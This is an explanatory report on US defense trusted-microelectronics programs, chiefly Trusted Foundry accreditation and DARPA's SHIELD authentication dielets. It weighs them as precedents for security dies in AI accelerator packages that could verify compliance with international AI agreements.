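# Pentagon Trusted-Microelectronics Programs as Precedents for Security Dies in AI Chip Packages

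## Chips, packages and the question of whom to trust

The United States Department of Defense depends on chips from a commercial industry it does not control. Since the 2000s it has paid for programs to make sure the chips in its equipment are genuine and contain nothing their designers did not intend. Some of these programs vetted factories and their staff, while others worked on the product itself. SHIELD, run by the department's research agency DARPA, produced an authentication circuit smaller than a grain of sand to go inside another company's chip. SHIP combined pieces of silicon from several makers in commercial housings.

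Researchers in AI governance have since proposed a physically similar device for a different purpose. They would put a small security circuit beside the processor in an AI accelerator, a chip for training or running AI models, so that one state could show another how it uses its accelerators. The military programs provide some experience in making such a circuit and fitting it into someone else's product. How much of that experience applies depends on who has to act honestly while the chip is designed, made and installed in a data center.

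### Dies, packages and six steps

A factory makes chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts it into rectangular pieces called dies, each carrying a circuit. A die is fragile and its contacts are too small for a circuit board, so an assembly firm seals it in a package, the housing that connects it to the board. A package may hold one die or many. A die meant to work with others in one package is a chiplet, and the layer of fine wiring between chiplets is an interposer. Most interposers contain only wires, but an active interposer also has circuits of its own. Heterogeneous integration means combining dies from different makers or manufacturing processes.

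TechWorks' industry article *Securing the Silicon Supply Chain* explains that a single-die chip has one accountable manufacturer, while the computing, input-output and memory dies in a chiplet package may come from different factories and countries, and yet another company assembles them. Each choice of supplier creates another chance for a counterfeit or altered die to get in. A security die, a separate die that identifies, monitors or restricts the others, would sit in such a package next to the main or host chip.

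The industry has no standard way of dividing up a chip's life. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, use eight stages, from first concept to scrap. Six steps are enough for asking who could cheat:

1. Design. Engineers draw the circuit with specialised software, buying ready-made blocks from other firms where they can. They end with a layout, a geometric description of every layer of the die.
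2. Fabrication. A foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, turns the layout into masks (stencils for light) and uses them to pattern wafers. Most chip design companies own no factory and rely on foundries overseas.
3. Enrollment of keys. Somebody loads a secret number, the key, into the die and records what a checker will need in order to test for it later.
4. Packaging. An assembly firm mounts the dies, connects them and seals the housing.
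5. Testing. Engineers run the part and compare its behavior with the specification.
6. Checking in the field. Whoever holds the part, perhaps years later, wants to know whether it is what the label says. One method is challenge and response. The checker sends a fresh random number, the die transforms it with its key, and the checker compares the result with what the genuine die would return. A recording of an old exchange is useless, because the number is new each time.

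The order of these steps varies. SHIELD loaded its keys at wafer probe, when needles make electrical contact with the dies before the wafer is cut, so enrollment came before packaging. Rekhi and colleagues put key loading after testing. Parts also take indirect routes between steps. In *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, a presentation by the program's manager and its contractor, Bernstein, Kane and Lantman follow one Joint Strike Fighter component that changes hands 15 times before final installation. They conclude that a chain of custody, a continuous record of who held the part, is unworkable in a supply chain this spread out. Their alternative was for the part to carry its own proof of identity.

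### Trusted parties

Every check in the sequence depends on something it does not verify. A field check is reliable only if enrollment was honest, and enrollment is reliable only if the die receiving the key is the one the designer drew. The root of trust is the component that must behave correctly for all the other checks to be reliable. Bernstein and colleagues use that phrase for the SHIELD die, which authenticated the chip around it.

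A trusted party is anyone whose misconduct could defeat a scheme without anyone noticing, whether or not that person deserves trust. A courier who steals a crate of chips is not a trusted party in this sense, because the buyer will notice that the crate is missing. A technician who copies keys during enrollment is one, because an accomplice can use the copies to make dies that pass every check in the field, and nothing in the records looks wrong. Much of the work of designing a scheme is reducing the number of trusted parties, or ensuring that several of them would have to conspire to defeat it.

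### Four threats

A recycled or remarked part came from the real manufacturer but is not what the seller claims. Someone has pulled it out of scrapped equipment or printed a newer date or a better grade on it. Bernstein and colleagues put two more cases in the same class: parts that failed the manufacturer's own tests but reached the market anyway, and extra parts that a foundry made without a license. They cite an estimate that counterfeiting costs American chip makers $7.5 billion a year in revenue. Most of this is ordinary crime by people who have no interest in what the chip will later do.

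A clone is made by someone other than the original manufacturer. Either another plant has copied the chip, or engineers have reverse-engineered a genuine one and made their own version, possibly with altered functions.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made during design or manufacture. It might leak data or make the chip fail on a signal. To keep it dormant through testing, its author typically makes it activate only on a very rare combination of inputs. Rekhi and colleagues point out that this gives the designer an advantage over the foundry, because the designer knows which combinations are rare. The foundry also has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where an inspector has a better chance of spotting it. On their ten-point scale of severity, a conspiracy of designer, manufacturer and integrator (the firm that joins the design blocks together) scores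 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The scale only ranks the cases, but the ranking matters because public concern about chips tends to focus on foreign factories.

Rekhi and colleagues also hold that nobody can insert a Trojan once the die has reached packaging. That is right for changes inside a die, but in a package with several dies, an attacker could more crudely swap one whole die for another. A security die is an obvious target.

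Finally, theft of a secret design does not damage the chips, but the owner loses the design's secrecy. The owner of an advanced design can hardly avoid this risk, because the foundry needs the layout to make the chip.

A defense against one of these threats may not work against another. Challenge and response works well against clones, because a copyist without the key cannot compute the right result. It does not catch a Trojan that the foundry has put into a genuine die, because that die is later enrolled, receives a valid key and passes. To find the Trojan, an inspector could image a sample of dies layer by layer and compare the images with the layout, but the inspector would need a copy of the layout, which creates another place to steal it from. This inspection would also miss a recycled part, because its circuit matches the layout and its only faults are age and a false label. A buyer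 can catch recycled parts with a register of when each serial number entered and left service, but the register does not protect the layout from a thief at the foundry. A common protection against that theft is logic locking, in which designers add gates to the circuit so that it works only after someone loads a key. Logic locking does not stop recycling, because a recycled chip received its key years earlier.

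### A security die for a treaty

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international agreement on AI into three components: rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical means of checking compliance. The guarantee processor is a proposal for the technical component. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues argue that states are reluctant to restrain their AI programs without assurance that their competitors will do the same. States could get that assurance by opening their programs to each other, but this would give away their technology. A neutral inspector who reported only whether each state was complying would solve the problem, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would accept. They therefore propose that hardware do the inspector's job.

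Their design puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small processor that outsiders can audit and that sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the same study, describes what this processor would do. It would gather evidence about the accelerator's work from sources such as the contents of memory, the instructions sent to the chip, the traffic between accelerators and their power use. It could then repeat a sample of the calculations to check whether the accelerator did what its operator declared. For this, Petrie and Aarne would like it to have as much computing power as one of the 192 processing blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's total. Guarantee processors on many accelerators would pool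 their results over encrypted links, since no single chip reveals much about a large training run. The result would be a signed certificate stating, for example, that a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations to train. The owner could share this certificate without handing over the model or the data.

In a stronger version, the guarantee processor could block the accelerator unless it regularly receives a fresh license or an approved update, every three months in the paper's example. Such a device would enforce a rule as well as report on compliance, and whoever controls the approvals could block the accelerator by withholding them.

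Petrie and Aarne say that a guarantee processor could go into future accelerators as a standalone chiplet or as part of another die. A major advantage of a small dedicated processor is that its makers can publish the whole design without exposing the accelerator's trade secrets, and outsiders have far less to examine. Building it into the main die makes it harder for an attacker to interfere with signals, because they never leave the silicon, and prevents anyone from diverting accelerators from the production line before the guarantee processor goes in. To get results soon, Petrie and Aarne would instead modify the network card through which accelerators exchange data, because outside firms might manage that without the accelerator designer's help. Of these options, SHIELD and SHIP bear most directly on the chiplet.

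Security dies in AI chip packages are still at the research stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the guarantee processor as requiring further research and development. As of December 2026, no treaty requires such hardware.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes two terms from computer security for the parties to such an arrangement. The prover is the state (or a company on its territory) whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the state or body that checks. The prover would own and operate the accelerators, including the guarantee processors, because the agreement concerns what a state does in its own data centers. Those data centers hold its most valuable models and perhaps military work, and no government is likely to let a rival run them. The party being measured would therefore hold the measuring device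 throughout its working life. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state determined to cheat could assign hundreds of specialists with advanced tools to the task.

### One buyer or two rival states

Trust is a problem in design and manufacture as well as in possession. Petrie and Aarne note that a state under verification, the prover, may help design and make the guarantee processor, and could leave a weakness to use later. The prover, in turn, has reason to fear that the device contains a hidden channel for spying or a means of sabotage, which could shut down its accelerators or, worse, introduce small errors into their work. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the study's third part, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall the speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.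 A government that believes this speculation, whether or not it is true, will not trust an American security die without checking it. The accelerators raise the same question, since Nvidia had designed most of those in use in 2025 and a single Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, had made them.

Aarne and Petrie propose safeguards, including open designs and joint oversight of factories. But Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the known ways of verifying a chip from design through manufacture and found none sufficient by itself. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, take that finding further and try to do without a chip that both sides trust. Their design for monitoring a data center's outside connections uses passive optical splitters, which let each side watch what the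 other side's equipment sends.

The Pentagon never needed to go that far, because it is one buyer checking its suppliers. A supplier may deceive it, but it alone decides which factories, laboratories and officials to rely on. If its own staff load the keys and keep the records, it does not have to satisfy anyone else. A treaty has two parties, and each may suspect the other as well as the suppliers. If an American agency loaded the keys into a security die bound for a Chinese data center, Washington would consider that a safeguard, but Beijing would consider it a reason to refuse the chip.

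## Trusted Foundry: accredited plants and cleared staff

Trusted Foundry, the Pentagon's oldest program for trustworthy chips, vets the companies that make them. Officials examine a company's premises, staff and procedures, and military programs buy their custom chips from the companies that pass. SHIELD, SHIP and the other later programs tried to cover chips and factories that this kind of vetting could not.

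### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

The Trusted Foundry program began in 2004, when the Department of Defense contracted with IBM to make advanced chips for the whole government, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit office. The department's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005), a budget sheet from that February, already has a line for Trusted Foundry, with $30 million to $44 million a year. According to the Potomac Institute, a policy research group, the IBM contract ran for ten years, and a renewal was to last from 2014 to 2023 in one-year options. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, joined the program through its purchase of IBM's chip business, which was announced in October 2014 and completed in July 2015. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (2023), a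 report to Congress by Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, for a panel of 27 experts, ties the program's origin to that sale, but the program was already about ten years old.

Two offices run it. The Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) handles the contracts. It pools small orders from many military programs, arranges for several designs to share a wafer, and supplies ready-made circuit blocks. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency in California, accredits the suppliers. The National Academies report that the department and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up TAPO together in 2004. By the time of the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), the proceedings of a workshop, the department was moving TAPO from the NSA to DMEA. (A footnote there dates the office to 2006, two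 years after the IBM contract that it is supposed to have arranged.)

The program depended heavily on IBM. GAO counted 64 accredited suppliers in August 2014, but only IBM had the leading-edge processes that the department needed. The Pentagon orders few chips, including some that no commercial customer wants, so it has very little influence on the market. IBM was so keen to leave the business that, according to Coleman's panel, it paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it. GlobalFoundries was based in the United States but foreign-owned. The government committee that screens foreign investments approved the purchase. Even so, a speaker at a 2015 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives reported that many members doubted the military could keep its lead in microelectronics.

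The arrangement survived, and in September 2023 the Defense Department and GlobalFoundries signed a ten-year deal worth $3.1 billion, with $17.3 million up front. Munoz, in *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*, calls it the third ten-year agreement between the two, though that count is correct only if it includes the contracts that IBM signed.

### The rule on custom chips

Military programs use accredited suppliers because DoD Instruction 5200.44 requires them to. The version issued by the Department of Defense (2012) applied the requirement to chips that were custom-designed, custom-made or tailored for a military use and were going into important systems. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), keeps the requirement and covers systems that include nuclear weapons, missile defense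 and protected satellite communications. Unlike the 2012 paragraph, it also lets the head of the military service or agency concerned approve another supplier, after considering the risks, if no accredited one is available.

The earlier rule had caused at least one long delay. Coleman describes a chip for military GPS receivers that needed a process no accredited plant offered. Officials refused the program's requests for relief from the rule, and its managers spent more than two years getting access to the technology under different safeguards.

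Most of the chips the Pentagon buys fall outside the rule. One participant in the National Academies workshop noted that it does not cover off-the-shelf components, which make up most of the chips in mission-critical systems. Another complained that program offices were lax in enforcing existing policies. Coleman's panel found that even some custom chips do not go through accredited suppliers. A commercial AI accelerator is also an off-the-shelf component, so the Pentagon could buy one that no accredited company had handled.

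### What accreditation requires and protects

DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists eight kinds of service that a company can be accredited for, including design, mask making, fabrication, packaging and testing. Because the program covers more than fabrication, the Potomac Institute calls the name "Trusted Foundry" a misnomer. Coleman's panel in one place describes the program as covering only fabrication, but elsewhere in the same briefing it includes design and packaging. Accreditation is available for most of the supply chain, but the panel found that past efforts had concentrated on masks and wafers.

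GAO reports that a company needs facility and personnel security clearances to qualify for accreditation. DMEA reviews each accreditation every year, and the agency responsible for industrial security also has oversight. In the examples Coleman's panel gives of a classified production flow, designers work on a classified network, cleared staff oversee the handling of masks and wafers inside the plant, and packaging takes place in a protected room. The chips do not need their own production line. Estimates of the cost of adding such a flow to a commercial plant ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, but the panel did not consider them credible without further analysis.

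According to DMEA, its trusted sources are supposed to maintain a chain of custody, keep supplies secure, prevent tampering, and protect chips from reverse engineering. Coleman's panel credited the program mainly with secrecy. It judged that Trusted Foundry ensures that classified information in a chip has not reached unauthorized people but, by itself, "does not offer additional assurance". The program relies on good commercial practice to produce the circuit as designed and does not verify the result. The panel thought it "reasonable to assume (but impossible to prove)" that cleared staff had not sabotaged production.

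The panel had some stake in the outcome, since it included employees of Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm but nobody from GlobalFoundries, and Microsoft was leading the pilot of an alternative that relies on factory data. Still, it recommended keeping Trusted Foundry for classified chips. Its main criticism holds regardless of its members' interests, because a background check provides evidence about a person, and DMEA's process does not also compare the finished circuit with the layout. Secrecy gives some indirect protection against outsiders, who will find it hard to design a useful Trojan for a layout they have never seen, but none against the cleared people who work with the layout every day.

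### The limits of the accredited plants

Chip makers name their manufacturing processes in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more circuitry into the same area. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the government was still working with a single leading plant, limited to 32 nm and older processes. Officials hoped to have newer processes from several plants by 2019. DMEA did not accredit GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process until 31 March 2023, and at the time it had no plan to accredit any process below 12 nm. GlobalFoundries announced that its plant in Malta, New York, had entered Category 1A, which the company describes as the highest level of security for accredited manufacturing.

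Fortune (2024) cites a National Academies finding that companies in the program often struggle to meet the Pentagon's requirements or to earn a return on its orders. Coleman's panel also saw a technical obstacle, because the newest plants are highly automated and already record data on every stage of production. The panel expected controls on staff to cost a lot there and add little.

The department has since made accreditation one option among several. Its June 2025 instruction, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (Department of Defense, 2025), lets its services and agencies use accredited suppliers, evidence about the chip and how it was made, or another risk-based method that the head of the service or agency approves. They must still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. For those who rely on evidence, the NSA published a catalog of threats to custom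 chips and a set of recommended practices in August 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*).

TAPO is also looking for more foundries. In *Rapid Assured Access (R2A)* (2026), a March notice to industry, DMEA asks companies whether they can offer an accredited production flow for work classified up to SECRET, but does not require them to. GovConWire's *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle* reports that the winners will share a $500 million ceiling and must operate their foundries in the continental United States. DMEA later extended the deadline for offers to 6 August 2026.

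For the most advanced chips, the government has turned to Intel. Gleason's *Intel Secure Enclave* describes a program with the Air Force that adds a "protected overlay" to Intel's commercial production, including its leading-edge 18A process. Tom's Hardware puts the program's value at up to $3 billion and dates the final agreement to November 2024. In July 2026 Intel finished RAMP-C, a related program that made early product prototypes for defense contractors on 18A, and began directing those customers to Secure Enclave.

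The 12 nm limit would matter less for a security die than for the accelerator beside it. GlobalFoundries could make the security die in Malta while another foundry made the accelerator on a newer process. The security die would be larger and use more power than if it were also made on the newer process, which might be a problem for a guarantee processor as powerful as Petrie and Aarne would like.

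### Who has to be honest

Going through the six steps in a chip's life shows how many people the program relies on.

| Step | Trusted parties | What the program does about them |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers, and the outside firms that supply their circuit blocks and software | Accredits design companies and clears their staff |
| Fabrication | Staff of the mask maker and the foundry | Clears staff, who oversee masks and wafers |
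| Enrollment of keys | Whoever loads the keys and keeps the records | Has no separate accreditation for this work |
| Packaging | The assembly firm | Accredits the firm |
| Testing | The test company | Accredits the company |
| Checking in the field | Everyone who has handled the part or its paperwork | Relies on the chain of custody |

DMEA and the officials who grant clearances belong in every row except perhaps the third, because a corrupt or careless decision by them could let the wrong person into any accredited company. The last row shows the largest gap. Accreditation gives a chip's owner no way to test the chip years later, so the owner can only consult the chain of custody, which Bernstein and colleagues considered unworkable.

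Clearing the design company's own engineers also doesn't cover the outside firms that supply it with design blocks. In the GPS project, which used the alternative safeguards, contracts required the chip designers to hand over all their design information so that government laboratories could check it. But licensing terms kept some critical blocks from outside firms out of the files, which limited the laboratories' ability to rebuild and verify the design. An accredited design company that buys blocks on similar terms would face the same problem.

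Coleman and the panel rated the risk of tampering as high in design, packaging, testing and configuration, the step in which someone loads software and settings into a finished chip. They rated it lowest in mask making and wafer fabrication, where they thought an attacker would find it extremely difficult to change anything undetected. This fits Rekhi and colleagues' view that a dishonest designer has an advantage over a dishonest foundry. The result is awkward for a program named after foundries, and more so for one that might make a security die, because loading the die's keys resembles configuration more than fabrication.

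### Could it supply a treaty's hardware?

Baker and colleagues list ways for the verifier of an AI agreement to gain confidence in the hardware and software it relies on. One is to use a designer and a foundry that the verifier trusts, and they note in a footnote that the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry program "may achieve this". They do not develop the idea, and its value depends on where the hardware will be.

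If the United States were the verifier, it would want chips for the computers on which it analyzes data from a Chinese data center. Baker and colleagues think a verifier in this position could avoid deliberate backdoors by buying from suppliers it trusts. It could also run the same calculation on devices from different suppliers and compare the results. An accredited plant would be a sensible supplier, since clearances are meant to keep out people recruited by a rival state. But the United States would benefit less from the program than a weapons project does, because the design of a verification chip might well be public, which would leave little to keep secret. The United States would also need some other way to find out whether the chip does what the design specifies.

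A security die inside the accelerators of a Chinese data center has to satisfy Beijing too. Its makers would hold their jobs because American officials had judged them reliable, and Beijing could reasonably conclude that they would be willing to help the NSA. The program's history would add to that suspicion, because the NSA was one of TAPO's two founders. Aarne and Petrie also mention the agency in connection with suspected weaknesses in two encryption standards.

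China also could not settle the matter by sending inspectors. The Malta plant can run classified chips through its ordinary production lines, so the United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese engineers examine its masks, wafers and records. The controls that make the plant acceptable to the Pentagon would keep out the inspectors a treaty would need. The United States could set aside a plant with no classified work and open it to both sides, but DMEA's accreditation would then add very little.

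GlobalFoundries' plant in Dresden has a different kind of certificate, issued by BSI, Germany's information security agency. The certificate, *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2026), is valid until June 2028 and is based on an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard with a published method. A foreign government can read the method and see which requirements the evaluators applied, but it would still have to trust the evaluators. The certificate covers the site, not any particular chip.

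After the sale to GlobalFoundries, the Pentagon kept buying chips from the company despite its foreign owner, and later gave its plant in Malta, New York, the highest accreditation. It did so because it could still decide who worked on its chips, inspect the premises and withdraw its approval. China has no such powers over the plant. It could accredit its own foundry and clear its own staff, but the United States would then have the same reasons to refuse the chips.

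## What DARPA's SHIELD program built

DARPA began SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense) in 2014 to give chip owners a way to test their chips in the field, which Trusted Foundry lacks. Its contractors were to make an authentication die, called a dielet, small enough to fit inside an ordinary chip's package and cheap enough to put in millions of chips. They got as far as prototyping two dielets and two kinds of tamper sensor, and developing ways to handle pieces of silicon that weigh less than a microgram.

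### The goal

DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014), which announced the program that February, called for a die 100 micrometers square that would cost less than a cent. The die, called a dielet, had to contain a full encryption engine and sensors that record tampering, and it would have no battery. An inspector would hold a small reader against the package, which would power the dielet by radio and relay a challenge and response between the dielet and a central server. The dielet's reply would include whatever its sensors had recorded.

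The dielet would also have no electrical connection to the host chip, so manufacturers could add a dielet without redesigning their products. A correct response shows that a genuine dielet is present, and the buyer has to infer that the chip in the same package is genuine too. That inference fails if someone can move a dielet from one package to another, so Kerry Bernstein, the program's manager, wanted the dielet to be "robust in operation, yet fragile in the face of tampering". Under a treaty, a SHIELD dielet could help identify an AI accelerator, but without a connection to the chip it could not report what the accelerator was computing.

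DARPA promised complete assurance against six kinds of fraud: recycled parts, unlicensed overproduction, test rejects, false labels, clones, and parts secretly repackaged for another use. The list does not include Trojans. Much of the promised assurance depends on when the dielet is inserted and who inserts it. If a dishonest employee fits dielets to parts that failed testing, those parts will pass as genuine.

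DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015) gave more detailed targets. A dielet would have up to 100,000 transistors and use less than 50 microwatts. An untrained operator anywhere in the supply chain would get a result on the spot.

### Contracts and schedule

In January 2015 DARPA awarded $12.3 million to the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to the research institute SRI International and $4.1 million to Draper, an engineering laboratory in Massachusetts, according to Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program*. The awards total $23.2 million. Northrop and SRI each developed a whole system of dielet, reader and software, while Draper worked on the sensors and on making the dielet break when someone tries to remove it.

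Northrop divided its work among several specialists, according to RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016). Sandia, a US national laboratory, worked on a heat sensor, and Kilopass, a circuit-design firm, supplied the memory. NoiseFigure Research was developing the reader, and RFID Global Solution was developing the tracking software. Georgia Tech's Packaging Research Center was responsible for cutting the dielets apart and handling them.

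Under the schedule in the same article, Northrop had until July 2016 to demonstrate the basic functions and until January 2018 to produce a complete dielet, an end-to-end authentication, and 1,000 dielets ready to insert. In the last year, ending in January 2019, it would fit dielets into products and set up the system at several equipment manufacturers. Testers would then mix counterfeits with genuine parts to see how well the system caught them. Northrop hoped that full production could start in 2019. It won the second phase, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *Northrop Grumman zeroes-in on technologies to protect military from counterfeit electronics*.

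### Two designs

Both teams met the size target, but they used different foundries and processes.

| | SRI International | Northrop Grumman |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry and process | TSMC, 28 nm | GlobalFoundries, 14 nm |
| Length and width | 100 × 100 micrometers | 100 × 100 micrometers |
| Thickness | 30 micrometers | 20 micrometers |
| Stored data | 256-bit key and 64-bit identifier | 320 bits for key and identifier |
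| Tamper sensor | None among the features on its poster | Soldering heat |

The poster *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, by Kane, Braun and others on SRI's team, describes their dielet. An ordinary radio tag is a small chip wired to a much larger antenna, which makes the tag too big to hide in a chip package. SRI put two antennas on the die itself. The die also holds permanent memory for the key and an engine for AES, the standard US encryption method. SRI reports that a complete check takes one to two seconds, including the time to reach the server over the internet.

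Northrop's dielet is best documented by its suppliers and by people who attended its talks. Kilopass (2017) announced that its memory took up less than a quarter of the die and used 10 microwatts when read, a fifth of DARPA's power limit for the whole dielet. The memory holds 320 bits, exactly enough for a key and identifier of the sizes SRI used. Storing this data therefore took a large share of the smallest authentication chip DARPA could commission, and the encryption engine, radio, antenna and sensor had to fit in the rest.

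An antenna this small also has a very short range. A research chip 116 micrometers on a side, slightly larger than a SHIELD dielet, draws its power over a 5.8 GHz radio link and works within about a millimeter of its reader. An inspector would need to know where on the package to place a SHIELD reader, and Northrop planned to mark the spot.

Sources disagree about where the dielet's identity came from. AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, a defense electronics association's interview with Serge Leef, who had taken charge of SHIELD by 2019, describes a physically unclonable function, or PUF. This is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations, so each die has its own signature and nobody has to load one. But SRI and Kilopass describe a key held in memory. Leef may have meant a different version or been explaining the idea loosely. The difference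 matters because somebody has to generate a stored key and could keep a copy.

Trusted Foundry covered neither dielet's process at the time. TSMC is Taiwanese, and the most advanced process at Trusted Foundry's leading plant was still 32 nm in 2017. DARPA was therefore building its root of trust in commercial plants, with processes newer than any the Pentagon had vetted. This suited SHIELD's purpose, since people who recycle old chips are unlikely to have accomplices in a leading foundry. A state might have one, and a buyer guarding against that would need some evidence that the foundry had made the dielet as designed.

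### Recording heat, X-rays and removal

Someone who recycles a chip usually has to melt the solder that holds it to its old circuit board. The SHIELD teams used that heat as evidence. Sandia's sensor for Northrop was a thin film whose electrical resistance changes permanently when it gets hot enough, which a reader can detect later. The goal was to register temperatures of at least 220 °C. (RFID Journal converts this to 392 °F, which is actually 200 °C.)

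*Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies*, by Freifeld and Chaparala, describes Draper's sensor, which works differently. It stores electric charge on a floating gate, a piece of conductor surrounded by insulation, much as flash memory does. Heat or radiation gives some of the charge enough energy to escape, and the remaining voltage shows roughly how much exposure the sensor has had. Draper put sensors through a soldering oven up to five times, with about 90 seconds above 200 °C on each pass, and plotted the voltage left after each one.

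Counting the passes is useful because legitimate parts are heated too. A chip sold as new should never have been soldered to a board, so even one pass is suspicious. A chip already on a board must have had at least one pass, so the suspicious sign is more passes than its paperwork accounts for. Draper planned to charge and calibrate the sensor at a trusted site, remove access to the programming circuit, and check the device again after packaging.

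X-rays can also lower the sensor's voltage. In Draper's tests, a dose of about 700 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) lowered it about as much as one pass through the oven, so an inspector cannot tell from a single voltage reading which of the two occurred. A three-dimensional scan detailed enough for reverse engineering delivers around 20,000 rad, which is much harder to mistake for soldering. Freifeld and Chaparala conclude that the sensor would certainly detect any attempt to reverse-engineer a chip with X-rays. Their results support a narrower claim, because they used only one 50-kilovolt source and note that a quarter of a millimeter of Kovar, a metal alloy used for package lids, would have blocked its X-rays completely. Higher-energy X-rays penetrate better, and the poster reports no test with them. It also reports no results for parts that have spent years in a warehouse, although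 old stock is a large part of the counterfeit problem.

To stop people from moving dielets, Draper etched a pattern of trenches into the back of the silicon under the circuit. On a test wafer 10 micrometers thick, trenches 7 micrometers deep left 3 micrometers of silicon in places. Prying the die loose should then shatter it or bend it enough to ruin the circuit. But the die also has to survive being picked up, placed and sealed in. Draper chose the patterns using computer models of the stresses, then made and broke many versions. Some were stronger than a plain die.

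This protection is mechanical, so a patient attacker might get around it by cutting out the dielet together with the material that holds it. More recent research tries to make a tag's attachment to the item part of its identity. In *A Packageless Anti-Tampering Tag*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) check how very high-frequency radio waves scatter where the tag meets the item. Moving the tag to a fake item changes that boundary, so even an undamaged tag should fail the check.

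### Getting a dielet into a package

The foundry first delivers a wafer carrying millions of dielets. SRI loaded the keys at this stage, while the dielets were still in rows and a machine could find each one. A factory then grinds the back of the wafer until it is 20 or 30 micrometers thick. If the customer wants Draper's trenches, they go in after the foundry has finished the circuits, so a second facility would have to work on the wafers.

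The next step is to cut the wafer into dielets. The cuts run along gaps called dicing streets, and narrow streets leave room for more dielets. Northrop's streets were 20 micrometers wide, according to *IFTLE 363 IMAPS 2017 Part 4* (Garrou, 2017), a report on a packaging conference.

Once loose, the dielets are very hard to handle. A Northrop dielet has a volume of 200,000 cubic micrometers and weighs about half a microgram, so static electricity or a slightly sticky tool can easily keep it from dropping when it should. In 2015, DARPA's researchers made dummy dielets with no working circuit just to practice cutting, sorting and placing them. In 2017, Northrop still called picking and placing dielets "challenging", but Garrou reports that it had a technique by then for inserting them into host packages.

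SRI's demonstration used a Xilinx FPGA, a chip whose circuit the customer can configure after manufacture, in a flat Kyocera package with 228 leads and a small recess for the dielet. Bernstein and colleagues give two options for finished products, a custom package with a similar recess or a dielet glued to the outside with epoxy. The recess protects the dielet better but requires changing the package, and not every manufacturer will do that for a military customer that orders few chips. Glue works on existing parts but leaves the dielet where an attacker can reach it.

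The reader has to power the dielet and communicate with it through whatever covers it. Plastic and ceramic let radio waves through, but a metal lid over the dielet would block them. Large AI accelerators usually have a metal cooling plate pressed against the top of the package, so a radio-powered dielet would have to sit near an exposed edge, or inspectors would have to remove the plate.

Under DARPA's 2014 notice, the chip's manufacturer would insert the dielet, or someone would attach it to parts already known to be good. SRI later planned to install the dielets at a separate SHIELD facility. Manufacturers would ship their packaged chips there, and the chips would then go back to the manufacturer or on to a distributor. This would let chip companies join without buying new equipment. But the plan would add another stop to a supply chain that Bernstein and colleagues already considered too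 long to police, and any counterfeits that got into a shipment before it reached the facility would leave with genuine dielets.

### What a one-cent dielet would cost

DARPA's price target covered only the dielet. Chorosinski, a packaging engineer at Northrop, likewise gives a target of about one cent for the dielet. The following illustrative estimate uses assumed round prices, not data from the program.

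A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. If the centers of neighboring dielets are 150 micrometers apart, each dielet takes up 0.0225 square millimeters, and the wafer has room for about 3.1 million of them before any losses. Northrop's own figures were higher, at 3.5 million in RFID Journal and about 4 million in Garrou. If a finished, thinned and cut wafer costs $5,000 and 80 percent of the dielets work, the 2.5 million good ones cost 0.2 cents each. The wafer could cost $25,000 before the silicon reached a cent per dielet, so DARPA's target looks comfortable for this part of the cost.

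Testing costs are harder to keep down because they depend on the number of dielets, not their size. If a test machine costs $100 an hour to run, each second of testing costs about 2.8 cents. At one second per dielet, including loading the key, a single wafer would take 36 days, and testing alone would cost nearly three times the target. The machine would have to test dozens of dielets at once. Testing 50 at a time would lower the cost to about 0.06 cents per dielet.

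Placement is harder to speed up, because each package needs its own dielet in its own well. A machine that costs $100 an hour and places 5,000 dielets in that time adds 2 cents to the cost of each. This brings the total to a little over 2 cents per dielet, mostly for placement. The total excludes the altered package, shipping to and from a SHIELD facility, the readers and the server.

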